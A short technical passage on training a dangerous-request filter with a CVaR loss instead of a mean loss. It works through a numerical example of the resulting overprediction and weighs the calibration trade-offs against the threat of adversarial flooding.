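CVaR falls as p rises to 0.5, then increases again. The filter trained on CVaR therefore gives every request a 50% chance of being dangerous. That matches the tail, where half the requests are dangerous, but it is five times the overall rate of 10%. The filter's mean loss is 0.69, whereas predicting 10% for every request would give 0.33.

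Whether this is a fault depends on why the developer chose CVaR. At α = 0.8 the adversary can make dangerous requests five times as common, which makes 50% the right forecast. A developer who expects attackers to flood the service may want that. If the developer trusts the 10% and only fears the consequences of missing a dangerous request, it is better to train the filter on the mean and lower the probability at which it blocks requests. Adjusting the CVaR-trained forecasts to match observed frequencies would also restore calibration, but in this example it would turn 50% back into 10% and undo everything the CVaR training had changed.
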